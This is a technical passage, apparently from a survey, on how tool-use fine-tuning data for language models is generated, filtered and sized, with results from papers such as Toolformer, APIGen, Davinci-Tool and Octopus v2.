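Training sets now often include the teacher model's written reasoning, which gives the student a procedure to imitate as well as an answer. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tests this on questions about long documents. The researchers changed names and numbers in public documents so that the teacher couldn't rely on memory, and kept only questions the teacher answered much better with the document than without. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 9,625 of the teacher's answers with their reasoning.

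The student's score on CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied documents, rose from 13.7% to 16.0% with 100 training examples, 20.2% with 1,000, and 22.8% with the full 9,625, where it was still rising. Its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles unlike the training questions, rose from 47.4 to 63.8. The student was already an assistant and scored 94.2 on a standard test of following instructions, so learning basic assistant behavior can't explain these gains. Its score on SimpleQA, which tests memory for facts, fell from 20.9 to 18.7.

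So the 2023 result still holds for facts but no longer for skill in general. It is less clear whether the reasoning was new to the student. Kimi-K3, the strongest of the three teachers with 27.0% on CL-bench, produced the weakest student, at 19.7%. The best student came from Qwen3.8-2.4T, which scored 23.9% itself. If SFT just transferred ability from teacher to student, the strongest teacher should have produced the best student. The result would make more sense if a student benefits most from reasoning it can already almost produce, and Qwen3.8-2.4T does belong to the student's own model family.

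### Format and skill in a tool call

LIMA gives a small example of assistant style without the ability to act. Asked to order a pizza, it answered "Sure", gave a placeholder where a link should have been, explained how to use the website, and finally admitted that it couldn't place the order. Teaching it to write a tool call instead would be largely a matter of format, but ordering the right pizza would take more. The four decisions in a tool call divide roughly as follows:

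| Decision | Mostly format | Mostly skill |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | Writing the marker that opens a call | Recognising a gap in its own knowledge or in the request |
| Which tool | Copying the name exactly from the schema | Telling similar tools apart by their descriptions |
| Arguments | Notation, argument names and types | Working out the values |
| Handling the result | Waiting for it, then replying in ordinary sentences | Combining it with other information and noticing errors |

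None of the experiments on facts or style involved tool calls, so this division is an inference from them. If it holds, the abilities in the format column should need about a hundred examples, and those in the skill column should keep improving with more.

The closest evidence on teaching a model whether to call a tool comes from another experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They used a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The first model had learned, imperfectly, to recognise what it didn't know. The same method could teach a model when to look something up if a search call replaced "I don't know" in the training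 data.

The relabelled model also declined to answer too often. It got only about 36% of all questions right (61.8% of 58.7%), so it must have declined some it would otherwise have answered correctly. For a model with a search tool, this would mean some needless searches. Copying the decision to search from a teacher is also a problem, because the teacher's calls reflect gaps in its own knowledge, and a smaller student has different gaps.

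Choosing between tools depends largely on understanding their descriptions, which the model mostly learns to do in pretraining. SFT can make the model less likely to use that ability. If every training example offers the same weather function, the model can reduce its loss by memorising the function's name without reading the schema.

The risk of training on a tool call's arguments depends on where their values come from. The model only has to copy an order number that the user gives, but it has to recall an airport code that appears in the recorded call and nowhere in the input. If it doesn't know the code, the record is an unknown fact in the sense of Gekhman and colleagues. Training on many such records could plausibly make the model worse at recalling codes it does know. The closing sentence of a trajectory carries less of this risk because the fact it reports is usually in the tool result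 just above.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested something close to the handling of tool results. They wrote 100 questions about news from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Each needed one further step of reasoning, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. They put the relevant news item into the prompt, much as a search tool would. The base model got 34 right. After SFT on the LIMA examples it got 48, and after SFT on about 2,700 older questions, many of them needing the same kind of reasoning, it got 71. General assistant training accounted for 14 of the 37 points gained, and practice with the task accounted for the rest. Using a result therefore looks much more like a skill than a format, though the exact split is uncertain with only 100 questions.

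### Telling selection from addition

The claim that an ability was already in the base model is hard to refute after SFT, since anything the model then does can count as latent. Researchers therefore need to measure the ability before training, as Gekhman and colleagues did with 170 attempts per question.

Success rates on whole tasks aren't enough to show whether SFT taught an agent a new ability. In the earlier ten-call example, a model that got 95% of its calls right completed about 60% of tasks. A base model that gets half its calls right would complete only about 0.1%, so it could easily fail several hundred times in a row. If SFT closed that gap, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it could already make every call. A fairer test would give the base model a correct record of the earlier steps and sample its next step many times.

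To measure how much of a gain comes from format, researchers could train one copy of the base model on real trajectories and another, as a control, on trajectories with the same layout but with calls that don't suit the requests. Any gain the two copies shared would come from format. The comparison between LIMA examples and maths examples is similar, but those two sets also differ in style.

Tests with invented tools would give the clearest evidence that SFT can teach a model something new. A researcher could make up a query language, show it to the model only in training examples, and leave its rules out of the schema at test time. If the base model almost never wrote a valid query, even with good prompts, and the fine-tuned model could write queries unlike any in its training set, SFT must have added knowledge of the language. If the schema explained the rules, the same success might only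 show that the model can follow a written description. The claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises is about how far a learned behaviour carries over to new cases, which is a separate question.

If a model learned to use tools just as well when only its attention layers could change, it probably didn't need to store much new information. Kaplan and colleagues tried this restriction with general instructions rather than tool use, and the model kept most of the improvement from ordinary SFT. Judges preferred its answers in 47.2% of comparisons, against 50.5% for ordinary SFT and 38.8% for the base model.

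Even when fine-tuning clearly selects an ability that a midtrained base model already had, that ability could have come from ordinary web text or from agent trajectories in midtraining.

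## How tool-use examples are made and checked

A tool-use example needs a request, a suitable tool call and, for longer tasks, realistic results from the tool. Some early projects made examples by recording people. WebCPM, which Hu and colleagues include in their survey, used records of people browsing the web. Now that models write most examples, developers put much of their effort into rejecting bad ones.

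### Inserting calls into ordinary text

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) made tool-use examples from web text, without requests or a teacher model. They had GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion weights, insert calls into the text wherever a tool might help. The five tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

For each tool, a prompt shows the model a few passages with calls inserted. A program then goes through a new passage and finds the positions where the model is most likely to start a call. It samples several calls at each position and runs them all. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a good position is just before "29%", and a good call divides 400 by 1400.

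The program keeps a call only if its result makes the following text easier to predict:

```
gain = min(loss with no call, loss with the call but no result)
       − loss with the call and its result
```

The loss here is a weighted version of the one used in SFT. It covers only the next five tokens, with weights that fall from 1/3 to 1/15, so the call has to come right before the text its result helps predict. Suppose the loss is 2.6 with no call, 2.4 with the call alone, and 0.9 with the call and its result. The gain is 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, which passes a threshold of 1.0 but not 2.0. If the gain were measured from 2.6 instead, the tool could get credit for a hint in the wording of the call.

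Strict thresholds remove most of the data. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the calculator examples from 3,680 to 138, and the Wikipedia examples from 207,241 to 13,944. Schick and colleagues therefore chose a separate threshold for each tool.

This method selects calls that fill gaps in the model's own knowledge, so it avoids copying a teacher's searches. On three sets of incomplete factual statements, the fine-tuned model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 points. It used the question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases, partly because the program started a call during testing whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely.

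The filter also limits which tools the method can teach. Looking up a publisher helps predict a sentence about a journal, but cancelling an order doesn't help predict anything on a web page, so examples of actions like that have to come from another source.

### Writing requests for documented tools

Most pipelines for assistants give a model the documentation for a set of tools and ask it to invent requests that would use them. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline behind xLAM, a public function-calling dataset from Salesforce. The researchers began with 16,464 web functions from an online marketplace and discarded those with unusable documentation, no arguments or no working response. They kept 3,539 and added 134 Python functions.

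To make an example, a program samples one or more functions and a few existing examples, then asks a model for a new request and the calls that would satisfy it. Some prompts ask for a request that needs several calls at once, or a choice between similar functions. Others ask for vague or misspelled requests. Each candidate then goes through three checks:

- **Format.** The output has to parse, and every function and argument has to exist in the documentation.
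- **Execution.** A program runs the calls and rejects the candidate if any of them fails.
- **Meaning.** Another model reads the request, the available functions and the results, and judges whether the calls do what the user wanted.

Candidates that pass all three also join the pool of examples shown to the generating model.

### One request through the checks

Take the weather function again, and suppose the model invents the request "Is it warmer in Paris or Oslo right now?" Here are four answers it might propose, in shortened notation:

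```
A  get_weather(city="Paris")

B  get_weather(location="Paris and Oslo", units="celsius")

C  get_weather(location="Paris, France", units="celsius")

D  get_weather(location="Paris, France", units="celsius")
   get_weather(location="Oslo, Norway", units="celsius")
```

A fails the format check because the schema has no argument named "city". B has the right format, but the weather service has no place called "Paris and Oslo" and returns an error. C runs and returns a correct temperature, so a pipeline with only the first two checks would keep it. The check of meaning should reject it, because one temperature isn't enough to compare two cities. D passes every check and enters the training set with temperatures in Celsius, which the user didn't request.

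Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 candidates from each of four generating models. Three of them fared as follows:

| | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Mixtral-8x22B | DeepSeek-V2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed format | 4,311 | 1,680 | 817 |
| Failed execution | 15,496 | 5,073 | 3,359 |
| Failed meaning | 6,424 | 6,863 | 2,165 |
| Passed | 13,769 | 26,384 | 33,659 |

Execution caught the most errors for the weakest of these models. For Mixtral-8x22B, the semantic check rejected more candidates than either of the other checks did. It rejected about a fifth of those that had run successfully, so running the calls is not enough, even with a fairly capable generator. But the semantic check relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, so the number of examples that passed may not match the number that are correct.

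The answers in this dataset consist only of calls, so they give no practice in reading a result or recovering from an error.

ToolACE, another pipeline from 2024, has a model invent the tools as well. Other models play the user, the assistant and the tools, and the pipeline checks the dialogues with both rules and model judgements. Inventing tools allows far more variety, but the calls can't be run to show that they work because there are no real functions behind them.

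Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GenesisFunc*, also check dialogues without running the tools. A program applies fixed rules, GPT-4o gives each dialogue a confidence score, and people review those that break a rule or score below 0.75. The human review took only about 15 hours. Over 80% of the errors left after the automatic checks were in the arguments rather than in the choice of function or the understanding of the request, probably because a plausible but wrong value breaks no rule. Xu and colleagues took their 1,000 tools from BFCL itself, which is a reason for caution about the resulting model's BFCL scores.

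### Simulated tools and real servers

Multi-step examples need tool results, which a model can invent. For SimFC, the simulated part of Olmo 3's tool-use data, Ettinger and colleagues collected tool descriptions from xLAM, ToolACE and public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 then wrote entire trajectories, including the user's messages and the tool results. Different prompts asked for several user turns, several calls in a row, parallel calls or a refusal. A filter removed trajectories that called an unavailable function or didn't follow the requested pattern, but these checks can't detect unrealistic tool results.

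When a model writes the request before the tool calls, it tends to spell out every step. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* by generating the calls first. In their example, one call looks up a film's showtimes and the next books a ticket for the first showing. A model then writes a request that mentions only the booking, so the model being trained has to work out that it needs the showtimes. To check that the request still makes sense, a model predicts the calls from the request alone. The pipeline rejects the example if the predicted calls leave out essential parts of the original ones.

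The pipeline also simulates errors. A model compares a wrong call with the right one and writes a hint that serves as the error message. For example, if a call tries to log zero calories, the tool returns a message that the count should reflect actual intake. Real error messages are often less helpful, so the simulated errors may be easier to fix than those the trained model will encounter in use.

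Ettinger and colleagues also collected trajectories from real servers. GPT-5 wrote templates for questions about scientific papers, such as one asking for an author's three most cited papers on a topic, and a program filled in real names. A GPT-5 agent searched for papers and wrote questions about their contents. GPT-4.1-mini then answered both kinds of question using a live database of scientific literature.

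For web search, they took questions from existing benchmarks and from prompts that users had agreed to share. GPT-5 rated each question on how much searching it required, whether its answer could be verified and whether it needed a long response. Only questions rated 4 or 5 out of 5 went to an agent with search and browsing tools. A filter then removed trajectories that had the wrong format or, where a reference answer existed, a wrong answer. The training data contains GPT-5's summaries of web pages because whole pages are very long. The student model therefore trains on cleaner text than a browsing tool normally returns.

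The real and simulated sets have different strengths:

| Dataset | Tool results | Different functions | Trajectories with several steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Real | 8 | 42.3% |
| Web search | Real | 3 | 76.1% |
| SimFC | Simulated | 42,600 | 23.8% |

Connecting a real server takes work, so data from real servers covers few functions. But a question that needs research naturally leads to a chain of calls in which each depends on the previous result. Simulation can cover almost any function, though Ettinger and colleagues found it easier to generate extra user turns than long chains of calls for one request.

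These percentages can mislead because SimFC is about seven times as large as the two real sets combined. It contains roughly 48,000 trajectories with several steps per request, while the real sets contain about 15,000. The main advantage of the real data is therefore that its results and errors actually happened.

### Checking the outcome

Yuan and colleagues built all the data for *Davinci-Tool* in environments that a program can reset to an earlier state and inspect for changes at the end. They used three methods, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro generating the trajectories.

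Their method for existing software, such as simulated phone apps and online shops, has a model explore the software without a task while a program records what the model achieves. A model then writes a request for that outcome without giving away the steps. The request is sure to be possible because the outcome has already been achieved. The program resets the software, and a model carries out the request using a guide that is based on the exploration and left out of the training example. If the task changes something, the final state has to match the one from the exploration, apart from details such as timestamps. If the task only looks something up, the answer has to match the recorded evidence.

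For each single invented domain, a model writes a small software system with its own records, tools and rules. The pipeline then runs the tools, checks their behaviour against the rules and corrects any mismatches. Each task has small programs that test its separate requirements, and a trajectory must pass all of them. If a change the user wants is already in place at the start, the pipeline rewrites the task, because a model might otherwise pass by doing nothing.

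The third method links two to four invented domains through shared people, records and rules. In one task, the agent has to use a note about a call with a microscope vendor to update a reminder on a phone.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on six combinations of this data. In the table, MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of tasks that use varied MCP tools:

| Training data | Trajectories | τ²-bench | BFCL v4 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
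|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Existing software | 13,824 | 78.9 | 57.4 | 28.1 |
| Single domains | 8,026 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 29.2 |
| Joined domains | 8,545 | 83.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 |
| Existing software and single domains | 21,850 | 79.4 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Single and joined domains | 16,571 | 82.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| All three | 30,395 | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |

The combinations differ in size, so the table can't show exactly how much each method contributes. But size doesn't explain the MCP-Atlas scores. Training on joined domains alone beat training on the other two sources together by almost 16 points, with fewer than half as many trajectories. Joined-domain trajectories are about twice as long, but the set was still smaller in total tokens. The same data gave the worst result on BFCL, so no single source was best on every benchmark. Small differences mean little here because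 Yuan and colleagues used 89 MCP-Atlas tasks, so the last 2.2 points in the MCP-Atlas column amount to two tasks.

*Davinci-Tool* also fine-tuned the model on Toucan-1.5M, a much larger public collection of examples from real MCP servers. With that data, the model scored 77.7 on τ²-bench, 41.9 on BFCL and 22.5 on MCP-Atlas, well below its scores with the full *Davinci-Tool* mixture. Outcome checks may account for some of the gap, but the *Davinci-Tool* mixture also had a newer teacher and different tasks.

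### Using the model's own attempts

A verified trajectory from a teacher may still be very different from anything the student would write. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) consider this mismatch the main reason SFT damages existing abilities. The alternative is *rejection sampling*, in which the student attempts each task and is trained on its own successes.

*ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple method for making and checking examples. Its agents search a bank of solved image questions for examples that will help with a new one. Three models each made a fixed number of attempts per question. The pipeline kept an attempt only if its tool calls were valid, it stayed within its resource limits and its final answer was fully correct. Each model then trained on 4,000 of its own successful attempts.

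This method can't produce examples of tasks the model never completes. It mostly selects behaviour the model already has. Du and colleagues get around part of the problem by giving the student a hint. They start with a successful trajectory from a teacher and keep an outline of the reasoning and the order of the tools. They remove the final answer, hide the arguments of the calls and replace numbers and dates with placeholders. The student sees this outline while it works on the task with live tools, but has to find every value itself.

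The student gets up to six attempts at each task. The pipeline stops an attempt that makes more than 20 tool calls, gets more than three errors or repeats an identical call too often. A judge model then compares each completed attempt with the teacher's answer three times, and the majority decides, so a correct attempt can fail if the teacher was wrong. To catch students that copied from the outline, another filter rejects any attempt that mentions the outline, shares more than 80% of its four-token sequences with the teacher's reasoning, or gives an answer without using any tools.

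Finally, two more models vote to keep, rewrite or remove each trajectory. A stricter version of this vote kept only 37% of the trajectories, but Du and colleagues didn't use it in the final recipe. They also reused the same data when they moved to a stronger base model, so some of the model's "own" attempts in the final training run may have come from a different model.

### Bad steps in successful trajectories

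These outcome checks all accept or reject a whole trajectory. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory2Gym* that a successful trajectory can still contain steps a model shouldn't imitate. In their example, a customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. The shop's software would accept both exchanges, so a filter that only checks whether calls run would also keep the unwanted bottle exchange.

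The model that generates the trajectories may have access to information that the student model never sees, such as an order number. Its tool call works, but a student trained on that call learns to make up order numbers.

Hu, Wen and colleagues therefore decide step by step what to train on:

```
m_t = (task succeeded) × (required steps happened in order)
      × (this call was valid) × (this call was justified)
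```

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a step becomes a training target only if it meets all four conditions. A call is justified if the tool was available and any identifiers in the call had already appeared in the conversation or in a tool result. The loss mask excludes the other steps from the loss, as it did the deliberate mistakes in *FaithEyes*. For example, if a customer lookup by email fails, the student trains only on the recovery, in which the agent asks for a name and postcode and tries again.

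Masking doesn't help if the data contains few recoveries. In a pool of 34,772 candidates, 40.9% had at most two steps suitable for training, and only 10.0% had a suitable step after a real error. Hu, Wen and colleagues therefore designed new tasks around rare sequences of events and had a teacher carry them out in working environments.

They tested four of their choices on Qwen3-8B, using the average score across τ-bench, τ²-bench and BFCL:

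| Choice | Alternative | Score with alternative | Score with choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add tasks with rare sequences | Use the existing pool | 69.08 | 72.63 |
| Train only on justified steps | Use looser targets from successful trajectories | 65.22 | 67.97 |
| Select for varied sequences | Select at random | 68.23 | 70.55 |
| Weight trajectories equally | Weight the pieces of trajectories equally | 59.94 | 67.97 |

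Data preparation software may split one long interaction into several training examples. As a side effect, that interaction gets more weight in training than one that stays whole. If one interaction is split into three examples and another stays whole, the first gets three quarters of their combined weight. In the last comparison, correcting this raised the τ²-bench score from 52.5 to 74.2 and accounted for most of the 8-point gain in the average.

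The direct evidence for training only on justified steps is weaker. This restriction raised the average score by 2.75 points, with similar gains on all three benchmarks, but each version ran only once. A single airline task in τ²-bench can change the average by 0.56 points, so the whole gain is equivalent to about five such tasks. The comparison for rare sequences is harder to interpret because the amount of training data also changed and the BFCL score fell by almost 3 points.

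## How large tool-use training sets are

Published tool-use training sets range from about 5,000 examples to several million, but their developers count examples differently. Some count a whole conversation as one example, some count each of the model's turns, and some include the same conversation more than once.

Two early tool-use training sets, both from 2023, differed widely in size and coverage. Gorilla paired about 16,000 instructions with calls to roughly 1,600 machine-learning functions, one call per instruction. ToolLLM had about 126,000 requests and worked solutions covering more than 16,000 web functions. The company Glaive AI released Glaive, a set of chat-like conversations, the same year.

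*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compares Glaive with xLAM and ToolACE, the two 2024 sets described earlier. Salesforce followed xLAM with APIGen-MT, a small set of longer conversations. *Magnet* (2025) describes a set for training a specialist tool-calling model. The set in *ToolMind Technical Report* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines several public sets with the team's own conversations. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for the tool-calling part of Nvidia's public Nemotron data. In the table, a multi-turn conversation is one with several user messages, and dashes mark missing figures.

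| Set | Year | Examples | Distinct tools | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 2023 | about 16,000 | about 1,600 | – | Single |
| ToolLLM | 2023 | about 126,000 | over 16,000 | – | Single, with several steps |
| Glaive, version 2 | 2023 | 112,960 | – | – | 93% multi-turn |
| xLAM | 2024 | 60,000 | 3,673 | – | Single |
| ToolACE | 2024 | 11,300 | 26,500 | – | 4.5% multi-turn |
| Magnet | 2025 | 34,000 | – | – | Mixed |
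| APIGen-MT | 2025 | 5,000 | – | – | Multi-turn |
| ToolMind | 2025 | 368,611 | over 20,000 | – | Mixed |
| Olmo 3, tool-use part | 2025 | 227,579 | about 42,600 | – | Mixed |
| Nemotron tool calling | 2026 | 707,052 | – | 3.8 billion | Mixed |
| Davinci-Tool | 2026 | 30,395 | 2,260 | 397 million | About six calls per trajectory |

The tool counts are uncertain too. Salesforce's researchers count 3,673 functions in xLAM, while Laskar and colleagues count 4,211. The schemas in *Davinci-Tool* list 4,672 tools, but Yuan and colleagues found that the trajectories call only 2,260 of them. The model never practises using the others, but seeing them in its input makes the choice of tool harder.

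### What counts as one example

Suppose the user in the weather exchange then asks about Oslo, and the model makes a second call and gives a second answer. The model has now written four messages, two calls and two answers. Yuan and colleagues would count this as one example, because they count stored conversations. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a public post-training recipe from Amazon, splits a conversation wherever the model finishes responding to the user, which gives two examples. Yang, Le and colleagues split it at every assistant message, which gives four.

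Each ToolMind sample contains the conversation up to and including one assistant message, and only that message counts towards the loss. Messages that a judge model rejects don't become samples. This procedure turned the 5,000 trajectories of APIGen-MT into 25,109 samples, and 40,161 new trajectories into 163,180. The new part of ToolMind is therefore five times as large as *Davinci-Tool* when counted in samples, but only about a third larger when counted in trajectories.

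Splitting creates more samples without creating more text to learn from. If a trajectory has k assistant messages and each step adds the same amount of text, the total the model has to read grows by this factor:

```
(1 + 2 + … + k) / k = (k + 1) / 2
```

Splitting a five-message trajectory into one sample per message makes the model process three times as much text, because the early steps are repeated in every later sample. The number of tokens in the loss stays the same if the unsplit version also trains on all five messages. But if the software averages the loss by example, the split trajectory has five times the influence of an unsplit one.

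The other sets in ToolMind changed size in less predictable ways:

| Source set | Original examples | ToolMind samples | Samples per original example |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-MT | 5,000 | 25,109 | 5.0 |
| BUTTONInstruct | 8,000 | 21,202 | 2.7 |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 101,363 | 1.7 |
| ToolACE | 11,300 | 7,327 | 0.6 |
| Glaive | 112,960 | 20,017 | 0.2 |

Glaive shrank by more than 80% even though most of its conversations have several turns that could be split into separate samples. xLAM grew even though each of its records contains only one request and the matching calls, so the extra samples presumably come from the reconstruction that Yang, Le and colleagues did along with the filtering. The number of conversations they started with is also unclear, because they report a total of 111,941 but the sets they list add up to at least 252,421.

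Some developers repeat examples on purpose. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on a seven-billion-weight open model from Beijing, describes 20,217 research trajectories, each included both with and without written reasoning. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) took the tool-use prompts from Olmo 3, added new reasoning, and included each example three times to give tool use more weight. If it used all 227,579 prompts, that came to about 683,000 examples, counting repeats. A second round of SFT then used the Olmo 3 versions of the same prompts.

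### Duplicates and examples without calls

Other repetition is accidental. Before training on Glaive, Laskar and colleagues removed superficial differences from the user queries and tool names, then compared them. They discarded 65,256 examples as near-duplicates, which they put at 58.5% of the set. The same check removed 3.5% of xLAM and 0.9% of ToolACE. Near-duplicates still have some use, since they act much like extra epochs on the same material, but they make a set look far more varied than it is.

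Many of the remaining Glaive examples contain no tool call. The table below lists the training sets after Laskar and colleagues removed duplicates and set aside some examples for testing. The last column is the product of the first two.

| | Examples | Calls per example | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 56,443 | 1.69 | about 95,000 |
| Glaive | 46,204 | 0.34 | about 16,000 |
| ToolACE | 9,715 | 0.79 | about 8,000 |

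The 30,395 trajectories of *Davinci-Tool* contain 190,410 calls, about twice as many as xLAM and twelve times as many as this version of Glaive. *Davinci-Tool* ranks first by number of calls but third by number of original examples, where Glaive ranks first. Total calls are also an imperfect measure, because a model can learn from examples in which it rightly answers without a tool. No call appears in 73% of the Glaive examples and 56% of those in ToolACE, while xLAM has no examples without a call.

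Some training sets also include data from others. ToolMind includes material from xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive, and Rufus-Air includes ToolMind. Adding up the published counts to estimate how much tool-use data exists would therefore count some xLAM requests three times.

### From examples to tokens

Dividing the 3.804 billion tokens of the Nemotron tool-calling data by its 707,052 records gives about 5,400 tokens per record. That is many times the length of the weather exchange, partly because the count includes schemas, user messages and tool results. The same calculation for the other parts of the SFT mix in *TrajLong* gives very different lengths:

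| Part of the mix | Records | Tokens per record | Share of records | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 707,052 | 5,400 | 58.7% | 36.9% |
| Customer-service conversations | 278,880 | 4,400 | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| General chat | 207,865 | 1,200 | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Web search | 5,968 | 25,500 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Software engineering | 5,115 | 60,400 | 0.4% | 10.1% |

Software-engineering trajectories make up fewer than one in 200 records but a tenth of the training tokens. About half of that share comes from their length. Peng and colleagues also sampled the five parts at different rates, which roughly doubled software engineering's share and lowered tool calling's. The size of a published set therefore doesn't show how much of a model's training it supplied.

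The loss mask removes most of the tokens in a long trajectory. Peng and colleagues measured this on two collections of trajectories for midtraining. The coding trajectories averaged about 82,600 tokens, of which a mask would keep 22.5%. The search trajectories averaged 65,900 tokens, of which it would keep 9.8%, or about 6,500 tokens, because most of the text comes from web pages.

Chang and colleagues report trained tokens separately, which makes Rufus-Air one of the clearest accounts of a large SFT mix. They started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion weights, and used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. The examples contain 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion remain after masking:

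| Category | Examples | Share of examples | Share of trained tokens | Trained tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 3,568,388 | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General chat | 1,599,070 | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,100 |
| Science and engineering | 1,359,334 | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Maths | 1,146,108 | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 792,807 | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agent | 549,222 | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,700 |

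This mix is mainly about using tools when measured by examples, since the general-agent category has more than twice as many as any other. But maths has twice as many trained tokens as the general-agent category. Maths and coding-agent data together make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the trained tokens, because maths answers contain long reasoning and coding agents take many steps.

The number of examples is the better measure of how many different situations the data covers, provided that few are duplicates. The number of trained tokens more closely reflects each category's influence on the weights if the software averages the loss by token, although tokens the model already predicts well have little effect.

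### Tool use as a share of the whole mix

General-purpose SFT mixes differ widely in how much tool use they contain, partly because developers count different things as tool use. The counts that Yang, Liu and colleagues list for each kind of data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* add up to roughly 26.6 million examples. Conversations in which the model chooses among several tools account for 822,000 of these, or 3%. Adding 125,000 software-engineering trajectories and 490,000 command-line tasks raises the share to about 5%. Including the 3.1 million maths and programming solutions that call Python raises it to 17%.

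The share also depends on what the model is for. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two models that the company Poolside built for long programming tasks. It gives the share of agent trajectories as about 85% of SFT tokens, but its detailed breakdown adds up to 78%. Two parts of the Laguna data have the same number of examples, but the part with written reasoning supplies 45% of the tokens and the part without it supplies 30%.

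| Mix | Total size | Share for tool use | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZGCM-1* | 4.92 million examples | 3.5% | Examples |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues | about 26.6 million examples | 3% to 17% | Examples |
| Ettinger and colleagues | 2.15 million prompts | 11% | Prompts |
| Chang and colleagues | 9.01 million examples | 46% | Examples |
| Chang and colleagues | 27.0 billion trained tokens | 34% | Trained tokens |
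| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | about 40 billion tokens | 78% to 85% | Tokens |

The figures for Rufus-Air include both of its agent categories. Without the coding agents, they would be 40% of examples and 14% of trained tokens. The 3.5% in *ZGCM-1* covers research, software engineering and command-line work. It amounts to about 174,000 examples, nearly six times the number of trajectories in *Davinci-Tool*.

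### Typical sizes for three purposes

A developer who wants a model to call a few known functions predictably usually uses tens to hundreds of examples. Companies rarely publish such sets, so the best guide to their size is OpenAI's advice to start with 50 examples. Published sets with few tools are much larger because they teach long, open-ended tasks. Olmo 3 has 6,600 web-search trajectories for three functions and 22,600 trajectories on scientific papers for eight, while *ZGCM-1* has 20,217 research trajectories for two. For such tasks, 5,000 to 25,000 trajectories is typical.

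These sets provide thousands of examples for each function, whereas xLAM provides about 16 and ToolACE has only 11,300 examples for 26,500 functions. A model can memorise three functions from thousands of examples, but it can't memorise ToolACE's functions from so few. Broad sets like xLAM and ToolACE can only give it practice in reading descriptions of tools it hasn't seen before.

Most training sets for specialist tool-calling models have between 10,000 and 60,000 examples, including ToolACE, *Davinci-Tool*, *Magnet* and xLAM. A few are much larger, such as ToolMind with 368,611 samples and Toucan with 1.5 million trajectories. Developers often apply these sets to models that can already call tools. Yuan and colleagues started from a finished coding assistant, and Yang, Le and colleagues started from two general Qwen3 assistants. The range therefore describes how much data developers add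 to an existing ability, and a base model with no such training might need more.

For a **general assistant**, the tool-use part usually has between 170,000 and about 4 million examples, within a mix of 2 million to 27 million. Olmo 3 and *ZGCM-1* are near the lower end, and Rufus-Air is at the upper end. These projects start from base models, which have to learn the call format along with everything else an assistant does, and the finished model has to handle whatever schemas its users supply. Much of the data also comes from public sets that are easy to add, so the largest counts may reflect what was available more than what the model needed.

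## How many examples are enough

The size of a published training set shows how many examples its developers used, which may differ from how many the model needed. To measure the number needed, researchers have to vary the number of examples while keeping the tools, the teacher and the training method the same. In such experiments, the number needed depends mainly on whether the model will use the same tools it saw in training and on how long its tasks are.

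### A fixed list of tools

The easiest case is an application whose tools never change. *Octopus v2* (2024) describes a small model that controls an Android phone through 20 functions, such as setting an alarm or changing the screen brightness. Its developers started from Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion weights. They gave each function its own special token, so the model chooses a function by producing a single token. The prompt contains no schemas, because the model learns during SFT what each token stands for.

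Google's Gemini wrote the training requests and calls and then checked them. The developers trained separate models on different numbers of examples and compared them with OpenAI models that had all 20 function descriptions in the prompt:

| Model | Examples per function | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus v2 | 100 | 98.1% |
| Octopus v2 | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 98.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 97.1% |

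All these scores are multiples of 1/210, so the test probably had 210 requests. If so, the model with 100 examples per function got four requests wrong, and the model with 1,000 got one wrong. A difference of three requests is too small to show that the additional 18,000 examples helped. The experiment also has no result below 100 examples per function, so accuracy may have levelled off with far fewer.

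Harder requests took more data. For requests that need several calls at once, or a call whose argument comes from another call, the developers report needing 4,000 examples per function to reach the same accuracy, or 80,000 for 20 functions. One likely reason is the number of combinations, since 20 functions form 190 pairs. The developers give no scores for smaller sets on these requests, so the minimum could be lower. They also had little reason to look for it, because 1,000 examples for one function cost them about two cents.

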